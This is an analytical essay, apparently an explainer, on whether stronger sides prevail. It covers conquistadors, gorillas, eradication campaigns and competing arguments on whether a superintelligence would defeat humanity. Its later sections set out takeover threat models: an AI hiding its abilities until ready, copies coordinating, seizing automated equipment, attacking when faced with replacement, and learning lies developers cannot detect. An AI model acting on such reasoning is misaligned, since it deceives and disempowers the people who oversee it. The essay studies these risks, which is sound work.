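All these studies compare resources such as people, soldiers and weapons. The side with far more resources often failed to prevail, especially if it needed the other side's cooperation. This doesn't show that a far more *capable* agent would fail, because none of the studies measures capability and both sides in every war were human.

Some of the weaker side's victories may even be evidence that greater capability helps a side win. Arreguín-Toft's list counts the Second Opium War of 1856–60 as a failure for the stronger side. Britain and France won that war, so the stronger side must have been China, which had far more people. The same is true of the war of 1894–95, which Japan won against China. In both wars the victors had better weapons and better-organised forces, but the list's measure of strength doesn't include either advantage.

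Choosing the right strategy is a skill, so a more capable agent would probably make fewer of the mistakes that Arreguín-Toft describes. But strong states sometimes know what they should do and still can't do it in time. In parts of South Vietnam, small groups of American marines lived in villages and helped the inhabitants defend themselves. This worked militarily, but slowly, and the American public had expected a quick victory. An army also can't easily replace equipment, training and habits acquired for a different kind of war.

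### Small expeditions against empires

The Spanish conquests in the Americas are closer to a test of capability, since the invaders had far fewer people than their opponents. In November 1532 Francisco Pizarro and 168 men ambushed the Inca emperor Atahualpa in Cajamarca, with an Inca army of tens of thousands camped nearby. They killed thousands of his attendants, most of them unarmed, and took him prisoner. His subjects paid a vast ransom in gold and silver, but the Spaniards executed him anyway. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and took Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, two years later.

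In a 2020 essay, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues from these cases that a small group can sometimes conquer a large region quickly, even if it starts with a tiny share of the region's resources and knows little about it. The group needs better technology and strategy, but not necessarily much better. The Spaniards had steel and horses, but only a few slow guns. They were also divided, and Cortés had to defeat a second Spanish force that had come to arrest him.

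Many historians give the conquistadors less of the credit. Matthew Restall argues in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) that epidemic disease and divisions among the indigenous peoples caused much of what legend attributes to a handful of Spaniards. He traces the legend to conquistadors who wrote to the king to ask for rewards, and so had good reason to exaggerate what they had done and leave out who had helped them.

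At the siege of Tenochtitlan, Cortés had fewer than a thousand Spaniards and many tens of thousands of indigenous allies. The most important allies came from Tlaxcala, a state that had fought the Aztecs for generations. In June 1520, before smallpox reached the city, the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out and killed hundreds of them. The epidemic came that autumn and killed a large part of the city's population, including the new emperor. When Cortés returned in 1521, he also had more allies and had built ships to control the lake around the city, so we can't say how much of his later success was due to the disease.

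Pizarro arrived in Peru at the end of a civil war between Atahualpa and his half-brother. The war began after the previous emperor died, probably in an epidemic that had spread ahead of the Spaniards. Many of the Incas' subject peoples then helped the invaders.

These two factors affect Kokotajlo's argument differently. Recruiting allies takes skill, and an agent that can turn its opponents against one another is more dangerous than one would guess from the number of its soldiers. The epidemics were luck, because no Spaniard planned them or understood how they spread. After readers raised this point, Kokotajlo added the caveat that such takeovers may be possible mainly in times of chaos and disruption.

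His third case depends less on disease, because epidemics had not weakened the people Afonso de Albuquerque fought. Between 1507 and 1515 Albuquerque seized several of the most important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, including Goa and Malacca. But he took harbours he could defend from the sea and did not try to rule the large states behind them, and his attack on Aden in 1513 failed.

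Famous conquests are a biased sample, because few people remember the expeditions that failed. Pedro de Valdivia, one of Pizarro's officers, invaded Chile and founded towns on Mapuche land. His men had much the same weapons as the conquerors of Peru, and epidemics struck the Mapuche too. But the Mapuche had no emperor to capture and no capital to besiege. Lautaro, a young man who had worked as Valdivia's groom, had learned how the Spaniards used their horses and how quickly the horses tired. In 1553 he led an attack, sending in fresh groups of fighters one after another until the Spaniards were exhausted, and the Mapuche killed Valdivia.

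The Mapuche later bred their own horses. After another victory in 1598, they destroyed the Spanish towns south of the Biobío River or forced the settlers to abandon them. In 1641 Spain recognised the river as a frontier. The Mapuche kept their independence until the Chilean army occupied the region in the second half of the nineteenth century, more than 300 years after Valdivia's invasion.

The Spaniards' advantage over the Aztecs and Incas didn't guarantee success against the Mapuche, who were fewer and poorer but had no political centre to seize. It also helped that the Mapuche had decades to study the Spaniards and copy what worked, while the Incas had only a few months to understand Pizarro.

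### The gorilla problem

The conquistadors and their opponents belonged to the same species, so any difference in capability came from what they had learned and built. Writers on AI often compare humans with other animals to illustrate a larger gap. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that about ten million years ago the ancestors of gorillas gave rise, by accident, to the lineage that led to humans. He argues that gorillas now have no future beyond what humans allow them, because humans are more intelligent. Russell's *gorilla problem* is the question of whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside much more intelligent machines.

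Gorillas lost control of their future to humans, even though they are physically far stronger and a gorilla would usually win a fight with an unarmed person. People cleared forests for farmland and timber and hunted gorillas for meat, and no gorilla could understand what was happening or organise against it. Humans didn't need the gorillas' cooperation, and according to Sullivan, a stronger side is most likely to succeed when it doesn't need the weaker side to cooperate.

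Individual intelligence was only part of the cause, though. Humans as intelligent as we are lived in Africa for most of the past 200,000 years without threatening the gorillas' survival. That changed as people became far more numerous and accumulated tools and knowledge over many generations. The comparison supports the claim that a more intelligent kind of agent can eventually dominate a less intelligent one, but it doesn't show how long this takes or whether the first few of the more intelligent agents would succeed.

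Species under human control have also not always declined. In the Virunga mountains of central Africa, the number of mountain gorillas fell to about 250 in the early 1980s. Rangers and vets then began to protect them, and a census in 2015 and 2016 counted about 600. The gorillas recovered because some humans wanted them to live and restrained others who would have killed them.

### Extinction without intent, and survival in spite of it

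Humans did not set out to destroy most of the species they have wiped out. Hunters killed Steller's sea cow, a huge relative of the manatee, for food, and it was extinct within about 27 years of its discovery by European explorers in 1741. Passenger pigeons numbered in the billions in the early nineteenth century, but hunters killed them for cheap meat, farmers cleared the forests where they fed, and the last one died in 1914. In both cases the hunters would have been better off if some of the animals had survived.

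Deliberate eradication has succeeded much less often. The two clearest successes are against viruses:

- *Smallpox:* The World Health Organization began an intensified campaign in 1967, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.
- *Rinderpest:* This disease of cattle and their relatives once caused famines by killing whole herds. International organisations declared it eradicated in 2011.

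Both viruses had weaknesses that made them unusually easy to eliminate. Smallpox spread only among people, so once vaccinators had protected everyone around each case, it could not survive elsewhere. Its rash was easy to recognise, and one vaccination gave lasting protection. Rinderpest also had no permanent carriers, and an effective vaccine existed.

Mosquitoes have proved harder to defeat. In 1955 the World Health Organization started a campaign to eradicate malaria, mainly by spraying houses with the insecticide DDT to kill the mosquitoes that spread the disease. The campaign eliminated malaria from several countries, but many mosquitoes evolved resistance to DDT, and in 1969 the WHO gave up trying to eradicate malaria worldwide. People have done better in single regions. Brazil, for instance, eliminated an especially dangerous African mosquito around 1940, about ten years after it arrived.

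Rats have survived traps, cats and poisons for centuries, and some populations have evolved resistance to common poisons. Yet conservationists removed every rat from the island of South Georgia by dropping poisoned bait from helicopters, and declared it free of rodents in 2018. They could do this because the island is remote and few people live there. In a city, a few surviving rats could rebuild the population within a couple of years, and more would arrive from outside.

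The best-known human defeat by an animal was in Western Australia in 1932, when the government sent soldiers with two machine guns against about 20,000 emus that were eating and trampling farmers' wheat. The birds scattered into small groups when the shooting began, and many kept running after being hit. The army withdrew after about a month, claiming fewer than a thousand kills from nearly 10,000 rounds. But nobody had made a serious effort to win. When the government later offered hunters a bounty for each bird, they claimed more than 57,000 bounties in six months of 1934, and farmers also put up fences.

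The emus survived, but the farmers had only wanted to save their wheat. In China, by contrast, a campaign against sparrows killed enormous numbers of them but did not bring the larger harvests the government wanted. In 1958 the government told citizens to kill sparrows because they ate grain. People destroyed nests and banged pots to keep the birds flying until they died of exhaustion. But sparrows also eat insects, and the insects that survived damaged the crops. In 1960 the government took sparrows off its list of pests.

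We can therefore separate what people wanted from what happened to the other species:

| | It disappeared | It survived |
|---|---|---|
| **People tried to eradicate it** | Smallpox, rinderpest | Rats, malaria mosquitoes |
| **People had other aims** | Steller's sea cow, passenger pigeon | Emus, mountain gorillas |

A weaker species can thus die out without the stronger one intending it, or survive the stronger one's determined attempt to destroy it. A species can also survive without prevailing. Rats still live in our cities but do not decide what we build there, and viruses have no goals at all. These cases are evidence of how well a capable agent can impose an outcome on living things that resist mostly by breeding, hiding and evolving, but they are weaker evidence about a conflict with an opponent that can plan.

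### What helps the weaker side hold out

The weaker side's clearest advantage is that it often has more at stake. The Vietnamese and the Algerians accepted losses that no American or French government could have asked of its own citizens. But the people of Tenochtitlan also fought for their survival, and they lost. A willingness to suffer helps only if the opponent can tire of the war and go home, and if the weaker side survives until then.

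Dispersal helps the weaker side last. The Mapuche had no capital city to lose, and the emus scattered. The Incas depended heavily on a single ruler, and passenger pigeons nested in such dense colonies that hunters could kill thousands at a time. But dispersal helps little if the stronger side is destroying the whole habitat, as with the gorillas.

Rats and mosquitoes can also reproduce faster than people kill them, and each new generation descends from those that survived the last poison. Sea cows bred slowly and had no time to adapt. Insurgents replace their losses by recruiting, and an army that kills civilians often drives more people to join them.

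Allies can supply what the weaker side lacks, as the Soviet Union and China did for North Vietnam. But Arreguín-Toft finds that weak sides without outside support were still three times as likely to win when the two sides used opposite approaches as when they used the same one. Outside help can also go to the invader, as it did at Tenochtitlan, and allies can come from the stronger side, as the mountain gorillas' human allies did.

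Finally, the weaker side often survives because the stronger one holds back. Guerrillas leave their farms and families within the enemy's reach, so they depend on the enemy not to destroy them. In the Caucasus, Russian forces felled so much of Chechnya's forest in the nineteenth century that the fighters there lost their cover, and the resistance collapsed in 1859. When the British captured the first Boer capital in 1900, the surviving Boer commanders were almost evenly divided over whether to surrender. Arreguín-Toft writes that their faith in British civility tipped the decision towards a guerrilla war. The British responded by putting Boer families in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died, and the Boers surrendered in 1902.

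## Would a superintelligence prevail over humanity

Both sides in those wars were human. A *superintelligence*, meaning an AI system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, might have the kind of advantage over us that we have over gorillas. Humanity has never fought one, so predictions about who would win rely on theory, analogy and judgement. Whether a superintelligence would win a conflict is also a separate question from whether there would be a conflict at all.

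### The case that it would win

The best-known argument comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that Yudkowsky co-founded. He and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, make it in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). MIRI's *The Problem*, written mainly by Rob Bensinger and independently of the book, gives a shorter version. Together with an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the argument runs roughly as follows:

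1. *Options:* The real world allows far more kinds of action than a game does, and a superintelligence would find effective ones that no human had thought of.
2. *Speed:* It would think thousands of times faster than people.
3. *Copying:* It could run as many copies of itself as it had computers for.
4. *Coordination:* The copies would share goals and knowledge, so they would work together better than any human organisation.
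5. *Technology:* With these advantages it would soon have tools and weapons far ahead of ours.
6. *Timing:* It would hide its abilities until it was ready, and it could prepare several attacks at once, of which only one has to work.
7. It would therefore gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to give one agent complete world domination.

To illustrate the role of speed, MIRI describes a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed, and says we should expect at least this much. In one week they would do nearly 200 years of thinking. They would beat us for the same reason that a modern army would beat one from the eleventh century.

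MIRI acknowledges that research takes experiments as well as thinking. Suppose a human team needs ten years to develop a weapon, nine for thinking and one for tests. A team that thinks 10,000 times faster would finish the thinking in about eight hours, but if it ran the same tests it would still need a year for them, so it would be only about ten times faster overall. To do better, it would have to run fewer tests or quicker ones. MIRI expects a superintelligence to do both. It could plan each test as carefully as engineers plan a space probe, and it could work with tiny machines or engineered microbes, which allow faster experiments than anything of human size. The argument from speed depends heavily on how much time these methods would save.

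Under the sixth premise, humanity is like the jailer who has to stop every escape. However, one agent's plans are unlikely to be independent. A single mistake about how people would react might ruin them all, and a plan that failed in public would warn people about the others.

### Predicting defeat without predicting the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we don't have to know how a superintelligence would win to expect it to win. They are replying to the common objection that nobody can say how it would. An amateur playing chess against Stockfish can't predict its moves, since anyone who could would play as well as Stockfish, but he can still be sure of losing.

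In chess, we can predict that a far stronger player will win without predicting the moves, but our confidence comes from a huge number of games that started from equal positions. When titotal removed Stockfish's queen, the amateur became the favourite. To predict a defeat without predicting the moves, we need a rough idea of how the starting positions compare and how much capability matters in that kind of contest. MIRI thinks capability matters more in the real world than in chess because there are many more ways to attack. Hoel expected the real world's extra complexity to help the weaker side.

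### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains the first system with human-level abilities will be able to run an enormous number of copies.

Suppose training an AI takes 10^30 operations and running each copy takes 10^14 operations a second. One copy would use about 3.2 × 10^21 operations a year, so the computing power used for training could run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky likewise estimates several hundred million, which is more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces and reserves. The copies would have no bodies, but they could earn or steal money, recruit human helpers, set up sites that outsiders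 could not easily enter, and keep growing from there.

This version requires the copies to act together and to decide, instead of their owners, what the computers are used for. It doesn't require brilliant inventions. A company that rents out 300 million copies as assistants has given each one a separate job, where customers can see what it does. Copies of one system would probably share its goals, which would help them unite against us. But they would also share its weaknesses, as copies of KataGo do, so a method that caught one might catch them all.

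### Whether intelligence is what made humans powerful

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, doubts that humans became powerful through individual intelligence. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob is more powerful because he lives in a society that has shared and accumulated discoveries for thousands of years.

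If Grace is right, one human adds very little to the world's technology, and an AI system somewhat smarter than any human would add only somewhat more. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years to build the first atomic bombs, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the century. By this reasoning, anyone who expects a single, slightly superhuman system to invent better weapons by itself overestimates it by a factor of about 100,000.

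This is a good objection to scenarios with a single, very intelligent AI, but it has less force against Karnofsky's, in which 300 million AI copies would amount to a society. Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing what humanity knows and at coordinating. She thinks the outcome depends on how much thinking they do in total and how much of it serves their own goals. A group of systems slightly more capable than one von Neumann could probably not take over the world, but a group as capable as a million human civilisations probably could.

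People will have AI tools that pursue no goals of their own. An AI agent that makes pictures would have been far faster than an artist in 2015, but hardly faster than an artist using the image generators of late 2022. The relevant gap is between AI agents and people with the best AI tools, and it may be much smaller than the gap between AI agents and people without them.

Grace also asks how much *headroom* there is, meaning room for improvement above the human level. A fork is already about 95 per cent as good as a fork can be, so even a brilliant designer can't make one twice as good. She expects more headroom in contests, where an agent gains by being better than its opponent. War is a contest, so limited headroom in other fields would protect us mainly by slowing the research behind new weapons.

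Grace's evidence from everyday life is weaker. Elephants are much cleverer than gnats and have not conquered them, but the two have few conflicting goals. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence, which is a modest advantage. Grace uses chess to argue that human abilities vary enough for such comparisons to be relevant to superintelligence. The best and worst human players are about 2,000 rating points apart, which is a large part of the range from random play to the top and enough to decide practically every game. If people differ as much in general ability but only modestly in income, then money, allies and trust must matter a lot outside chess.

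### The limits of prediction

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, explain the mathematics behind Hoel's doubts about planning in a world as unpredictable as the weather. In a *chaotic* system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely then gives only ten more days of useful forecasts, because multiplying by a thousand is about the same as doubling ten times. Measuring them a million times more precisely gives only twenty. Greater intelligence can't eliminate the error, because no instrument is perfectly precise and quantum physics sets a lower limit on the error.

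Weather simulations become useless after about ten days. Heninger and Johnson think some important parts of human behaviour are probably unpredictable for similar reasons, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to control people precisely over long periods.

Readers on LessWrong replied that an agent can steer events without predicting them. An expert pinball player keeps the ball in the parts of the table where he can control it, without working out where it will be after 20 bounces. Another reader answered that steering a chaotic system takes constant contact. Once contact breaks, the system stops doing what the agent wanted, and opponents who react faster can cancel out a small push. For example, a person influenced by an AI system might recover by going on a retreat in the countryside.

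Chaos makes long, delicate schemes unreliable, and it gives people a reason to cut an AI system off from whatever the system is trying to steer. But it doesn't protect people from plans that work however events unfold, such as releasing a sufficiently deadly virus.

### Withholding access

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish an agent's capability from its power, which also depends on what the agent has access to. They expect people to keep controlling that access. Engineers already limit dangerous systems with fail-safes, monitoring and the rule that a program gets only the permissions it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone would put an AI system in charge of something important before it had proved reliable in less important work.

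Carlsmith's Open Philanthropy report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) lists what an AI system seeking power might need, including computing power, money, human helpers and machines it can operate. Some of these are hard to get in secret; a chip factory, for instance, costs billions of dollars. The value of hacking skill depends on the defences of the time, which may be much better than today's. Grace adds that AI systems do not grow richer by being useful if they own nothing and their owners keep the proceeds of their work.

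MIRI replies that developers build AI because they want it to change the world, so they give it the access it needs. A system buried deep underground with no connections would be safe but useless. A good record in minor jobs is weak evidence that a system is safe, because one that planned to seize power later would also behave well until then. The more the economy depends on AI, the more damage switching it off would do.

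Withholding access weakens an AI system, much as removing Stockfish's queen before a game weakens Stockfish, but the system's owners can make money by granting that access. Carlsmith expects competition to push companies toward granting it, since a cautious company may lose business to a reckless one. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection therefore applies most strongly to the first dangerous systems, which will start with little access, and less strongly to a system that waits until people trust it.

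Grace tests the whole argument for AI risk by rewriting it with corporations in place of AI systems. Corporations can do things that no individual can, their goals differ from ours, and they seek power, yet people keep them more or less under control. Anyone who makes the argument about AI has to explain why it does not apply to corporations. One explanation, from Carlsmith, is that corporations consist of people, so human abilities limit them and human values guide them, neither of which would be true of a company staffed only by AI systems.

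### Other AI systems as allies

If there are many advanced AI systems, some may side with humans. Carlsmith expects that a system seeking power would face defences built with the help of other AI systems, and perhaps rivals with different goals. A rival could block the system without caring about humans.

Such an ally may not look after our interests, however. The Tlaxcalans helped the Spanish destroy the Aztec empire and then lived under Spanish rule. Carlsmith makes a similar point about chimpanzees, which have no power over their future even though no single person or government rules the world. If nearly all the most capable systems sought power in ways nobody intended, humans could lose control even while those systems competed with one another. Systems with different goals might also make a deal at our expense.

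Friendly systems would have to be roughly as capable as hostile ones to protect us. This may be difficult, because making a system safe can cost money or reduce its abilities, which researchers call an *alignment tax*. If the friendly systems had a third of the hostile systems' strength, they would win one time in four under the contest success function with m = 1, and one time in 28 with m = 3.

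### Whether there would be a conflict

These arguments apply only if a superintelligence has a reason to fight humanity. MIRI thinks nearly any goal that leaves out human welfare would lead to conflict, for three reasons. Humans depend on matter and energy that the system could use for something else. They might also build a second superintelligence with different goals. And even if the first system ignored humans, its factories might make the planet too hot or too polluted for them to live on.

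Grace answers that taking over the universe would help with most of her own goals, including finding romance, but it would be so difficult and take so many resources that she never considers it. An AI system would choose differently only if a takeover were enormously easier for it than for her.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks what we can predict about an agent when we know nothing about its goals. He treats power as the range of outcomes, and probabilities of outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If one option offers everything another does and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to take it, but often each option offers something the other doesn't.

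For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

- An agent that is happy with every outcome except one prefers the first position, where it can rule out the bad outcome. In the second it would face that outcome one time in six.
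- An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second position, where its chance of getting it is 1/2 instead of 1/3.

We can't say which position an agent will prefer without knowing something about its goals. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose.

An agent's pursuit of power is easier to predict when it has a good chance of gaining absolute power, or something close to it. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, so no position serves an agent's goals better, whatever they are. When many agents hold one another in check, seeking power is risky and rules out other attractive options, such as a quiet life, so the general argument is little help in predicting what an agent will do. Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and leaves open whether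 it will be hard to give them good ones.

Whether an AI system would try to take over depends partly on its chance of success. Suppose it can achieve 60 per cent of what it wants within the limits humans set, all of it by taking over, and none of it if it tries and fails. It does better to try only if its chance of success is above 60 per cent. A system that expects its developers to replace it next month may achieve nothing by waiting, so it has reason to try even if its chance is 5 per cent. The first attempts people see may therefore come from weak systems that gain nothing by waiting, and people could infer little from their failures about a strong system that can wait.

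The legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez gives reasons to expect a superintelligence to avoid humans or cooperate with them. Avoidance makes sense if it can get what it needs where nobody lives, such as in outer space, and does not fear that the people it leaves behind will build a rival. It has reason to cooperate as long as people can do some work for it more efficiently than the alternatives. MIRI points out that horses were in this position until the car replaced them, and that their survival then depended on how much people cared about them.

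### What forecasters think

Carlsmith divides the risk into six steps and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened. In 2023, a group of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, estimated the same probabilities.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that plan, understand power and outperform the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 80% |
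| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 40% |
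| All six (overall estimate) | 5% | 1% |

The fifth step bears most directly on who would prevail. Multiplying the probabilities for the first four steps gives about a 14 per cent chance of a trillion dollars of damage on Carlsmith's estimates and about 10 per cent on the superforecasters'. They disagree much more about whether such damage would lead to humanity's defeat, where Carlsmith's 40 per cent is eight times the superforecasters' figure. Carlsmith chose 40 per cent because a trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is still very far from disempowering everyone, but a world that had let this happen would already be in serious trouble.

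Open Philanthropy also asked outside reviewers for their estimates. Eleven gave one for the fifth step, and the median was 50 per cent. The philosopher David Thorstad gave 0.5 per cent and an anonymous computer scientist gave far less than 1 per cent, while Kokotajlo gave 95 per cent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from 5 per cent to more than 10 per cent, but he did not publish a new estimate for this step.

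Other forecasts combine the chance of a conflict with the chance of losing it. Grace and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers. One group of respondents gave a median estimate of 10 per cent for the chance that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists gave a median 12 per cent chance that, before 2100, an AI catastrophe would kill over a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Superforecasters gave about 2 per cent. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments intervene forcefully and soon.

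These numbers help locate disagreements, but they are poor evidence about who would win. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting conflicts with AI systems. The respondents may also be unusual. Carlsmith notes that the people he discusses the subject with most are heavily selected for being worried about it. A participant in the 2022 tournament later wrote that their group hardly argued.

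The figures are also unstable. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for each step, his total ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his best guess moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. The superforecasters' median figures for the six steps multiply to about 0.2 per cent, a fifth of their overall estimate. Medians need not multiply exactly to the overall figure, but a gap this large suggests that the answer depends on how the question is asked.

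Reviewers may have had different conflicts in mind. An anonymous software engineer gave 90 per cent to the fifth step but only 10 per cent to the fourth. Someone who expects people to stop all but the most formidable systems would expect those few to win, while someone who expects many clumsy failures can accept the fourth step and doubt the fifth. The systems in Carlsmith's report also don't have to be superintelligent, since they only need to outperform the best humans at some important tasks. His 40 per cent is therefore probably too low as an estimate of the chance that a superintelligence would succeed if it tried to take power.

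### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement comes from different expectations about how fast AI systems improve, what resources they start with, how much warning people get and how many rival systems there are.

The faster AI systems improve, the larger the capability advantage a given head start provides. If one developer's system is six months ahead of its nearest rival, it is about 1.2 times as capable when capability doubles every two years, and 64 times as capable when it doubles every month. Yudkowsky and Soares take seriously the possibility that AI systems will improve themselves very quickly. Grace replies that technology has always helped to improve technology, and that a feedback loop can run slowly.

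An AI system's starting resources depend largely on what people build before it arrives. If factories, laboratories and weapons still need human workers, a hostile system has to win over or coerce those workers. Carlsmith thinks automated equipment would be much easier for the system to take over, and expects far more of that equipment by the time such systems exist.

Warning time matters because people can respond to smaller disasters. They cut back on nuclear power after accidents and have refrained from cloning humans. But scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to agree on the danger of global warming in the 1980s, and governments still have not solved the problem. Carlsmith also expects more capable systems to give fewer warnings, because they can better predict which misbehaviour people would catch. Developers who punish a system for lying may teach it to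 tell only lies they cannot detect. A long period without warnings might mean either that developers had fixed the misbehaviour or that their systems had learned to hide it.

The number of rival AI systems matters only if they are similar in strength and have different goals. If ten companies' systems all learned to deceive people in the same way, none of them would be an ally to humanity.

These facts are also connected. If AI systems go from human level to far beyond it within weeks, people will have little warning, rivals will have no time to catch up, and governments will have no time to restrict access. Slower growth would give people more warning and give rivals and governments more time to act. Someone's view about speed can therefore move their answers to the other questions in the same direction, which may partly explain why careful reviewers of the same report gave estimates of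 0.5 per cent and 95 per cent for the chance of humanity's defeat.
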